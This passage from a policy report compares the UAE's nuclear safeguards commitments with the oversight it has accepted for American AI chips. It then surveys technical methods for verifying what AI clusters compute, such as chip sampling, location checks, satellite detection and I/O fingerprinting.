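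Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE will have its first strong claim under the equal-terms clause. The clause is in the Agreed Minute, although the NUS Middle East Institute places it in US law and Sheikh's *What Washington’s Nuclear Gamble with Saudi Means* places it in Article 12. It entitles the UAE to details of the Saudi terms and to talks about amending its own agreement, but it doesn't guarantee an amendment. The secret side letters may be the most useful thing for the UAE to request, but the United States can withhold them if its laws or its promises to Riyadh require that.

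The UAE could argue that Saudi Arabia got better terms. Article 7 bans enrichment throughout the UAE, while Saudi Arabia may enrich if a study goes well and Washington agrees. The UAE also had to accept the Additional Protocol before it could import anything, and Saudi Arabia does not have to. Washington could reply, less convincingly, that Saudi Arabia has received only a study and has accepted limits on its choice of suppliers that the UAE, which bought Korean reactors, never faced.

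No Emirati official appears to have invoked the clause or publicly criticised the Saudi terms. The NUS Middle East Institute doubts that Abu Dhabi would seek new terms immediately, but expects it to react if Riyadh moves towards enrichment. That seems right, since the UAE can wait for the study, which would run until about the end of 2028. However, its rivalry with Saudi Arabia has intensified, and it might find it hard to accept the construction of a Saudi enrichment plant while its own law forbids one.

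If the UAE asked for parity on enrichment, that would most likely mean replacing the flat ban with a joint study of its own. Congress would presumably review the amendment, and the UAE would need to repeal its domestic ban. Only Taiwan's agreement would then meet the gold standard. If the UAE began enriching without an amendment, it would risk losing American support for the Barakah reactors.

Parity on inspection would be odder, because the UAE's Additional Protocol is an agreement with the IAEA and would remain in force even if Washington stopped asking for it. If the UAE tried to leave the protocol, it would also lose the IAEA's broader conclusion, and with it much of the reputation its officials now cite when they ask for chips.

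Abu Dhabi may prefer to trade its claim for something else, and Sheikh expects it to use the clause as leverage with Washington and rival reactor vendors. *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (Gavito, 2026) treats the Saudi agreement and the loosening of controls on technology exports to the UAE as parts of one effort to shore up Gulf allies after the war with Iran. There is no evidence that the UAE got easier access to chips in return for its silence on enrichment. But both decisions came in the same month, and the UAE would have had little reason to complain when it had just received what it wanted most.

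### Who gained by holding out?

Saudi Arabia refused the Additional Protocol for more than a decade and then got an agreement without it. A government deciding whether to accept inspection of its AI clusters could reasonably conclude that it should wait, since the United States may drop the demand for a partner it values enough. The UAE has particular reason to think so, because it agreed early and its neighbour later got easier terms.

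But waiting has set Saudi Arabia back. The UAE has four working reactors, while Saudi Arabia has one small research reactor without fuel. The NUS Middle East Institute estimates that a Saudi project would take at least seven years, which puts the first power plant in 2033 at the earliest, thirteen years after Barakah started up. A delay that long would do a buyer far more harm in AI, so a supplier that actually withheld chips until the buyer accepted inspection would have strong leverage.

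The 2009 agreement also shows that the UAE cared how its neighbours would be treated. The UAE kept its promise after Iran got better terms in 2015, so unequal treatment does not automatically end Emirati cooperation. But it had secured the equal-terms clause in advance, and it would probably want a firmer one before admitting inspectors to its data centres. Saudi Arabia is also buying advanced American chips, so the United States would have to demand the same access there and keep demanding it.

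## What oversight of its AI chips has the UAE already accepted?

Since 2024 the UAE has accepted a good deal of American oversight of its AI chips, nearly all of it to obtain them. Most of the detailed terms are secret. The published terms give neither American officials nor any other outsider a right to enter an Emirati data centre, and no international body has a role. Licences had been the United States' main way of imposing conditions, but in July 2026 it stopped requiring them for the UAE's most important chip buyers.

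### What Washington was worried about

American officials mostly feared that China would benefit from chips sold to the UAE. Smugglers could ship them to China, or a Chinese company could rent computing time over the internet on chips in Abu Dhabi. A hacker might also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

*Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into mainland China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. These figures cover every smuggling route, so they do not show that many of the chips passed through the UAE. The white paper points to middlemen in Southeast Asia.

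G42's own connections attracted suspicion. Just Security mentions G42's reported ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei, as well as American intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China. Ties to China had limited Emirati access to American chips under President Biden, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

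CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes a Biden administration policy of offering computing power "with strings attached", on the assumption that foreign governments would tolerate American procedures to get the best technology. The conditions were meant to protect the chips and to draw countries like the UAE away from China.

### Microsoft's deal with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership that included an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The UAE Embassy describes the agreement as a set of binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, with input from American lawmakers and national security officials.

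Despite its name, the embassy describes the agreement as part of a deal between Microsoft and G42, on which the companies consulted both governments. Microsoft is therefore the obvious party to check on G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The embassy gives no terms on audits, access to buildings or penalties.

Microsoft had mixed incentives as an overseer. Reporting a serious breach would endanger its investment, but ignoring one could make it liable under American export law. Microsoft could stop supplying G42, which is probably the most credible penalty in the arrangement.

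### The 2025 partnership and the Abu Dhabi campus

The two governments took a more direct role in May 2025, when they announced the five-gigawatt campus and a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The US Department of Commerce's public statement of the framework, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long and refers to "joint commitments" and "robust US security standards" without listing them.

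In a longer announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the US Department of Commerce said the two governments would strengthen "know your customer" checks, which establish who is really renting the computers. They would reserve the computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, according to a White House statement that KSL quotes.

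Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres. This could matter more than the other promises, because the US government can demand records from Microsoft or Oracle, and punish them, without needing the UAE's permission for an inspection. But according to the same announcement, G42 will build the campus and US companies will operate it "in partnership", so it is unclear how much control the American companies will have.

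The governments also promised to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. Officials may well have worked together before then, but monitoring seems to have been less urgent than other parts of the deal.

### The licence for 35,000 chips

Even with the partnership, each chip sale needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Reuters' sources said the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, and Middle East AI News puts G42's reported share at 20%, or 100,000.

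In October 2025 BIS approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, while G42's own applications remained stalled, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 received approval in November for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of its reported annual share.

The approval, announced in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, was conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS said it would monitor compliance continuously. It was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so it may have granted the licence before settling all the details.

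The department did not spell out the requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to publish them. The Washington Institute had also recommended clearer security requirements for chip exporters. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found significant gaps in the oversight mechanisms for the Gulf deals.

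On paper, this licence was probably the strongest oversight the UAE had accepted for AI, because a government agency was checking compliance under American export law. A company that breaks licence conditions can be fined or lose access to further American goods. However, no published term lets the United States take back installed chips, whereas the 2009 agreement lets it take back nuclear exports.

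The secret terms could include visits. American regulators have required outside oversight of AI chips elsewhere in the Gulf, at Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). The university runs the Middle East's fastest supercomputer under conditions drawn from its export licence, and the Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as the project's third-party security consultant. The firm calls this perhaps the most demanding compliance framework ever applied to an AI deployment. Its role in the project is a reason to discount that praise, as is the fact that some of its staff helped design G42's system at a previous employer, though the firm discloses both.

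American regulations also include a programme for "validated end users", approved foreign buyers that can receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the published standards for data centres, which cover physical, cyber and personnel security. The programme has long required applicants to accept on-site reviews by American officials. Washington could have copied this requirement for G42, but nothing public shows that it did.

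The KAUST case counts against the argument that the UAE's nuclear record makes it unusually open to AI oversight. Saudi Arabia refused the Additional Protocol, yet one of its universities accepted an outside overseer to get American chips. A research university is easier to inspect than a national AI company, and G42's unpublished terms may be just as strict. Still, the case suggests that wanting the chips matters more than a good nuclear record.

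### G42's own controls

The UAE's main answer to American worries is the Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance framework under which G42 runs advanced American chips. G42 says it developed the framework under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. Under the framework, G42 controls physical and electronic access, screens staff, logs activity and separates regulated systems from others. Some of the controls follow NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures written for US federal agencies. In November 2025, G42 said the framework was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

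If a Chinese company tried to rent computing time through a front company in Dubai, G42's staff would be expected to find out who owned the customer, refuse it or limit its account to an approved project, and keep a record of what it did. This could work well against an outsider trying to fool G42. But G42 would do the checking and keep the records, so American officials might not learn of a violation that G42 missed or hid.

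G42 has proposed a further system, the "Common Operating Picture", to give outsiders a more direct view, and released the details in late February 2026 (The National, 2026). It would continuously show where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It would also use cryptography to track work on the clusters down to the "token", the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes.

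It is unclear how much of this exists. The UAE Embassy says G42 is piloting the system and describes it, in the present tense, as tracking every token. G42 itself announced only its "intent" to develop the framework. A month later, the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Jacob Helberg of the State Department has called it voluntary and said it "could" give policymakers total transparency.

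Alvarez & Marsal goes further and credits G42's framework with already producing two AI models, Med42 and Jais 2. But the models' developers announced them in October 2023 and December 2025, before G42 announced the framework. The models show that G42 and its partners can build AI models, but they are little evidence of whether the monitoring works.

Even a finished system would differ from the IAEA's remote monitoring, which relies on the agency's own cameras and seals. G42 has not published any comparable way for an outsider to confirm that its data are complete. Using such data to determine what a cluster is computing is a separate, harder problem, and may not be possible.

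Emirati officials and executives argue these controls are enough. G42 told Semafor that it built its safeguards to "meet and exceed license conditions". Talal Al Kaissi, who runs its cloud subsidiary Core42, says companies must engineer trust and verification "directly into the compute layer". Their argument has some merit, because continuous logs can reveal things an annual visit would miss, and a company that wants years of further supply has good reason to protect the chips it has.

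The argument is much weaker if the suspected violator is G42 or the Emirati government. Just Security calls G42 state-run, and it would be unwise to rely on a state-run company to report its own government.

### "Demonstrable security compliance"

At the working group's first meeting in March 2026, the United States promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance". Helberg chaired the meeting with Mohamed Al Suwaidi, the Emirati investment minister. Officials from the US departments of State, Commerce, Energy, War and Treasury attended.

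The phrase made access conditional in principle, but the published accounts do not identify who would judge compliance, what evidence they would require or what the consequences of failing would be. The two sides agreed to hold technical exchanges on G42's monitoring system and to discuss how to make licensing more predictable. Less than four months later, the United States decided that G42 would not need licences for the time being.

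### The July 2026 rule

The rule took effect on 10 July. Its text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempts these buyers:

- **Emirati government agencies,** including the defence ministry and armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify under this heading.
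- **G42 and Core42,** until 6 April 2027.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, still needs licences, but BIS intends to "favorably review" its applications.

Just Security says the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology, while the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says it does not generally ease exports of advanced chips to the UAE. Both are partly right, because most Emirati companies still need a licence, but the exempt buyers include nearly everyone likely to run a very large cluster there.

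The rule exempts the armed forces from having to put their chips in G42's Regulated Technology Environment or report on their use. A verification system that covered only G42's clusters could therefore miss military uses of AI, just as inspections limited to Saudi Arabia's covered sites could miss activity elsewhere.

Some American controls remain. Exporters still must not knowingly supply prohibited users or uses, and Morgan Lewis notes that "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability of a violation. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. Officers in such posts commonly visit companies to confirm that American goods are where they should be. Such a visit is probably the most likely way for an American official to see inside an Emirati data centre, although the rule itself gives the officer no right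 to enter one.

It is unclear whether the security conditions on G42's earlier licence still apply to the chips it received under that licence. Just Security argued in August that the conditions would not apply to new purchases, including the limits on remote access from China, because the Commerce Department had imposed those limits through licences.

Under the terms of G42's exemption, it and Core42 will have to apply to stay on the list if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, a phrase the rule does not define. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of G42, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). American ownership would extend the reach of American law, but it would not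 by itself let anyone inspect a data centre.

*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) justifies the looser controls by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. The bureau adds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments. The UAE seems to have won the looser terms mainly through military support and money, and less through oversight.

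The decision's critics in Washington include Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, who called for Lutnick to testify about its national security risks, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. Al Kaissi defended the decision in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) and disputed commentary on it that he called "inaccurate".

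Chip deliveries have lagged behind the announcements. Just Security reports that G42 had received only a first batch, of unknown size, before the July rule. The UAE Embassy expects the campus's first 500 megawatts to come online in 2026, but in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* put the year's figure at 200 megawatts, which had not yet started operating. At 35,000 Blackwell chips per 100 megawatts, 200 megawatts would be enough for about 70,000 chips, twice what G42's November licence allowed.

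### Who may look, and at what?

| Arrangement | Who may look | At what | On whose authority | Published consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Presumably Microsoft | G42's security, data protection and export compliance | The two companies, after consulting both governments | None |
| US–UAE partnership, 2025 | A joint working group | Progress on shared commitments | The two governments | None |
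| G42's chip licence, November 2025 | BIS | Compliance with unpublished conditions | US export law | Nothing specific to G42, but general export penalties |
| G42's Regulated Technology Environment | G42, and perhaps American officials later | Location, access and use of American chips | G42, with guidance from both governments | None |
| July 2026 rule | BIS, including its officer in the UAE | Trade in sensitive American goods | US export law, with Emirati cooperation | General export penalties |

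The UAE has most clearly accepted reporting by the operator, which G42's licence required. G42 has voluntarily offered remote monitoring but may not have finished the system. American officials could visit, and may already have done so under secret terms or by invitation. There is no sign that anyone has formally proposed inspection of the UAE's AI clusters by an international body, or that the UAE has accepted it.

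### Conditions from a supplier

All of this is evidence that the UAE will accept outside scrutiny when its chip supply depends on doing so. It is weaker evidence that the UAE would admit inspectors from a neutral body under a treaty, who would check the UAE's own conduct and report on it to other governments.

The UAE's AI commitments also differ in form from its nuclear ones. When the UAE accepted the Additional Protocol, the state bound itself to a published list of inspectors' rights. Most of the detailed AI commitments come from G42, and the United States can tighten or relax its own conditions without the UAE's agreement. That flexibility helped Abu Dhabi in 2026, but a government might reasonably want more stable terms before opening its most valuable data centres to inspectors.

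A neutral inspectorate would have some appeal for the UAE because it would not be collecting information for the United States, which supplies the UAE's chips and competes with it in AI services. Other customers might also trust its findings more. The UAE has not publicly made this argument, and its officials have consistently presented American approval as what matters.

The July rule has probably made the UAE less willing to accept anything stricter. In 2009 the United States insisted on the Additional Protocol before it would license nuclear exports, but in 2026 it exempted G42 from chip licences before the company was known to have completed its monitoring system. Anyone asking for inspectors would now have to offer the UAE something other than chips it can already buy.

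G42's exemption expires in April, and Washington could reverse the whole policy. Just Security expected political scrutiny to intensify if control of Congress changed hands in November's elections. G42 therefore still has some reason to finish the Common Operating Picture. If it does, and gives American officials independent access to the data while no licence requires it to, that would be better evidence of Emirati openness than anything G42 promised while waiting for its first chips.

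## Can an AI cluster be inspected the way a reactor is?

Inspectors could already check that the chips in an Emirati cluster match a list, much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies at Barakah. Finding out what the chips have computed is much harder. Most of the technology for that is still at the design or prototype stage, and it would have to work without revealing a company's most valuable secrets to the inspectors.

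Researchers have already applied ideas from nuclear inspection to AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods, including data-centre inspections, energy monitoring and chips that report their location. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency, backed by a treaty under which only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

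A more detailed account came from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They started from a framework that the IAEA uses and broke the job into four questions:

- Did the operator really do the computing it declared?
- Did that computing comply with the rules?
- Did the operator use its known clusters for anything it did not declare?
- Does anyone have a hidden cluster?

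Anyone trying to cheat will exploit the question inspectors are least able to answer, so an inspection system is about as reliable as its answer to that question. Counting chips helps only with the last question, by showing that declared chips have not been moved to a hidden site.

| Nuclear tool | Nearest AI counterpart | Readiness in late 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and material accounts | A register of chips, owners and sites | Feasible now, but no complete register exists | Chips that nobody declares |
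| Item counting | Random checks of serial numbers | Usable now | Good fakes, and how the chips are used |
| Seals and cameras | The same, plus tamper-proof server cases | Cameras usable now; cases need development | How the chips are used |
| Remote monitoring | Location checks built into chips | Prototyped; Nvidia is developing a version | Chips in transit or in storage |
| Satellite images | Satellite images and electricity data | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or well-hidden sites |
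| Operating records | Protected records of what chips computed | Designs and partial prototypes | Jobs small enough to fall within the margin of error |
| Visits and swabs at undeclared places | Visits to suspected data centres | Visits feasible now; no equivalent of swabs | Sites that nobody suspects |

### Declarations and chip registers

Baker and colleagues propose that the owners and users of large clusters, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months, declare their chips and how they use them. The list of chips resembles a nuclear inventory. The declaration of use goes much further, because it would include trained models, data and code. Companies would submit these only through technology that hides the contents from inspectors.

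The US government does not have a full register even of American chips abroad. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that BIS can see quantities and buyers in licence applications and export filings. These records show what exporters have shipped, which may differ from what is in a given building today. Data centres approved as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so a working model for a register exists. But G42 does not currently need licences, so BIS can now see the company's new purchases only in export filings.

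A chip register has one advantage over nuclear accounts because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Belfield found that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The UAE makes no advanced AI chips, so if every supplier reported its sales to the country, inspectors could compare the total with what the UAE declared. This would require Chinese suppliers to take part, and it would not catch smuggled chips.

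Many existing AI chips would be hard to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15%, though it was looking just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

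### Counting chips

Suppose G42 declares a cluster of 35,000 chips, the number in its November 2025 licence. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. How many must they check to have a 95% chance of detecting missing chips?

Let *N* be the number of chips declared, *d* the number missing, *n* the number checked and β the accepted chance of overlooking the loss. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of falling outside the sample. The chance that all *d* of them fall outside is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives:

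n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With *N* = 35,000 and β = 0.05, the results are:

- 1,000 chips missing: about 105 checks
- 100 chips missing: about 1,030 checks
- 16 chips missing: about 5,980 checks

The formula is a good approximation. The exact answer in the first case is 104. The IAEA also uses an approximation to set its sample sizes, as two of its staff, Krieger and Burr, explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

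If each check took ten minutes, one inspector could finish 105 checks in a little over two working days. The size of the cluster hardly affects the number of checks needed, as long as the same share of chips is missing. On a full Abu Dhabi campus of 1.75 million chips, 105 checks would still be enough to detect that 50,000 were missing.

The work an inspection takes depends heavily on how small a loss it must detect. The IAEA bases its samples on the significant quantity, enough material for one bomb, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent number of chips. Baker and colleagues think in terms of thousands of chips, while a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Detecting the loss of 16 chips would take the same inspector about 125 working days.

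The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Advanced AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key, so an inspector can verify the identity of a chip that is switched on, much as a nuclear inspector looks for the blue glow of real spent fuel. If this test caught only 80% of fakes, the sample would have to grow from 105 to about 131.

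Inspectors might not need to enter the building. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They rate this as highly effective, though nobody has tried it for export controls. It should not be very disruptive, because data centres already replace broken chips. One study of 1,056 older Nvidia chips found a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, which would be about 158 chips a year in a cluster of 35,000. Newer chips sit in more tightly integrated racks and may be harder to remove.

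Physical inspection is the most mature tool for verifying AI clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Even a perfect count shows only that the chips are present. All 35,000 could be in their racks with valid keys while training a model that an agreement forbids.

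### Seals, cameras and location checks

The IAEA keeps its cameras in cases that reveal tampering, and Avellar and Grunewald propose similar cameras for data centres. Auditors could also direct staff as they carry a live camera through the building, asking them to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Both methods are cheaper than a visit but easier to fool now that AI can generate convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald rate them moderately effective and suggest using them between visits.

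Seals transfer less well to AI clusters. A cask of spent fuel can stay shut for years, but at the replacement rate above, staff would have to open servers in a 35,000-chip cluster about three times a week. Inspectors would need to reseal the servers each time or rely on camera footage of the repair. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server cases among the things engineers still have to design.

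Baker and colleagues also propose copying the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Most of the Abu Dhabi campus is still unbuilt, so inspectors could do this much more easily now than in a few years.

An inspector can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the round trip is at most 400 kilometres and the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. A server in Abu Dhabi could therefore confirm that a chip was in or near the UAE. This method has no close nuclear counterpart, because a fuel assembly cannot reply to a message.

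Developers have built a rudimentary version for H100 chips, and Nvidia is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method works only once the chips are installed and connected to a network, so it would not detect theft from a warehouse. A capable adversary could also manipulate the delays or take over a server.

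The United States may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, would require a mechanism for detecting the diversion of advanced chips exported to any foreign country. It would apply to chips sent to the UAE whether or not the UAE agreed. Congress is considering including the bill in its annual defence act. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's own development work makes his account believable.

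The bill also lists on-site audits as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a known schedule. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, because the sampling calculation works only if the host cannot prepare for the inspectors' choices.

### Satellites, power data and hidden sites

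A five-gigawatt campus would be easy to spot, but hidden sites would be much smaller. The methods for finding them work well only above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe one test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

The software identifies data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre has large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A one-megawatt centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1-megawatt centre fits inside a 12-metre container. The method is probably weaker in the Gulf, where big cooling plants are common. Newer chips also allow sites below the limit to hold more computing power. A 10-megawatt site could run about 3,500 Blackwell chips, each far more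 powerful than an H100.

Electricity data has a similar weakness. Steady power use day and night distinguishes a data centre from most offices, but not from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is trying to hide it, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

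Once inspectors had a suspect address, checking it would be fairly simple, because racks of AI chips are easy to recognise. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned where to look from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on those agencies too. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and visits to suspected sites as useful supplements, but put more weight on tracking chips from the factory onwards and on reports from insiders.

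Hidden sites would limit what an agreement could achieve even if inspectors monitored every large cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on declared chips cannot stop researchers from developing new methods in small secret data centres. The checks could still stop researchers from using those methods on the largest clusters, where the methods would have the greatest effect.

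An AI agreement would therefore need some version of the Additional Protocol's right to visit undeclared places, but its inspectors would have weaker clues about where to look than nuclear inspectors do.

### Records of what the chips computed

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check an operator's account of its computing, including repeating part of the work. Suppose G42 declares that it trained a model on certain data and hands over snapshots of the model saved during training. An inspector picks two neighbouring snapshots at random, starts from the earlier one and reruns the training between them. A result close to the later snapshot supports that part of the account. Operators might be able to fake snapshots for training they never did, and researchers are still working on tests to detect this.

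Rerunning declared work cannot reveal work that the operator left out, but inspectors could look for it by adding up the computing time. A cluster of 35,000 chips has 25.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for 23 million and power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, the remaining 2.2 million chip-hours are unexplained, which is equivalent to about 3,000 chips doing undeclared work all month.

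Inspectors have to estimate how much computing a job should need and how much the chips actually did, based on their power use. A 5% error in these estimates could let an operator hide 1.26 million chip-hours, or the full-time work of 1,750 chips. In this respect an AI cluster is more like a reprocessing plant, where inspectors have to rely on measurements, than a reactor, where they count solid objects.

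A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), would record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Devices on the cables would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it. The inspectors would keep the hashes while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had altered the data, the hashes would not match. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported one record in a thousand.

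Such a system could supply independent evidence that the records are complete, which G42's Common Operating Picture lacks. But nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would record only traffic between the cluster and the outside world, so it would not directly detect a secret job inside, though it should make it hard to get the results out unnoticed. Inspectors would also have to watch the building for unrecorded connections. The later checks would be harder because computers do not always reproduce an AI calculation exactly.

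Security features in the chips themselves could in principle produce the most precise records. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Flaws in a chip's design are often impossible to repair after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, for now, a determined state could get around both the chips' security features and the devices attached to them.

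### Training and service on the same chips

Enrichment and power generation happen in separate plants, so the UAE could give up enrichment and still generate nuclear power. By contrast, the same AI chips can train a new model one week and run a model for customers the next. Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more "dual-use" than fissile material, meaning its dangerous uses are harder to separate from ordinary ones.

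An agreement could try to separate training AI models from serving them to users. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while serving users generally requires less. Several proposals would therefore limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that a cluster could serve models but would be poor at training them. This would be the nearest technical equivalent of a reactor without an enrichment plant. However, the two uses are becoming harder to separate, because modern training includes long periods in which a model generates text, as it does when serving users. A limit would also make the cluster less useful for legitimate work.

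Inspectors may be able to tell from a cluster's pattern of power use whether it is training models or serving users. Baker and colleagues think this could help, but it is too coarse to show whether a particular training job was allowed.

### Few traces, and users far away

Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a swab years later, while a computation leaves only heat, an electricity bill and whatever records the operator chooses to keep. An inspector who arrives a month after a forbidden training run may find the same chips in the same racks running a permitted workload, so recording equipment has to be in place before the violation.

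A cheat could also take a trained model more easily than spent fuel. Moving two spent fuel assemblies takes a crane and a shielded cask, whereas a model's weights are a file that someone can copy while leaving the original in place. If inspectors discover the copying later, there is no equivalent of the American right to have nuclear material shipped out of the UAE.

Location checks cannot detect a foreign company renting chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, because the chips do not move. Inspectors would have to find out who the customer was and how much computing it received. Avellar and Grunewald describe identity checks on customers as an established method and audits of the computing supplied to them as a new one. They rate both as moderately effective. If inspectors found a violation, they would still have to decide whether to blame the customer, the cloud company or the host government.

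An Emirati company could remotely use chips rented in a country that has accepted no inspections, so an agreement covering only clusters in the UAE would not cover all Emirati computing.

At Barakah the IAEA deals with one Emirati operator. Much of the Abu Dhabi campus is for American cloud companies, so inspectors who wanted to know what it had computed would often need records from companies such as Microsoft or Oracle. Emirati consent would be necessary but might not be enough.

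### Protecting models and customers' data

Inspectors who examined an AI company's records could see its training methods, its customers' private data and the weights of its models. An inspector, or a hacker who broke into the inspectorate's computers, could steal a model that had cost billions of dollars to develop. A standard power reactor contains few secrets of comparable value.

Managed access would work well enough for counting chips, because the host could show inspectors only the serial numbers in the sample. It would work much less well for checking computations. A nuclear inspector can collect evidence by swabbing the floor beside a covered machine, but the evidence of an AI computation is the same model, data and code that the host wants to keep secret.

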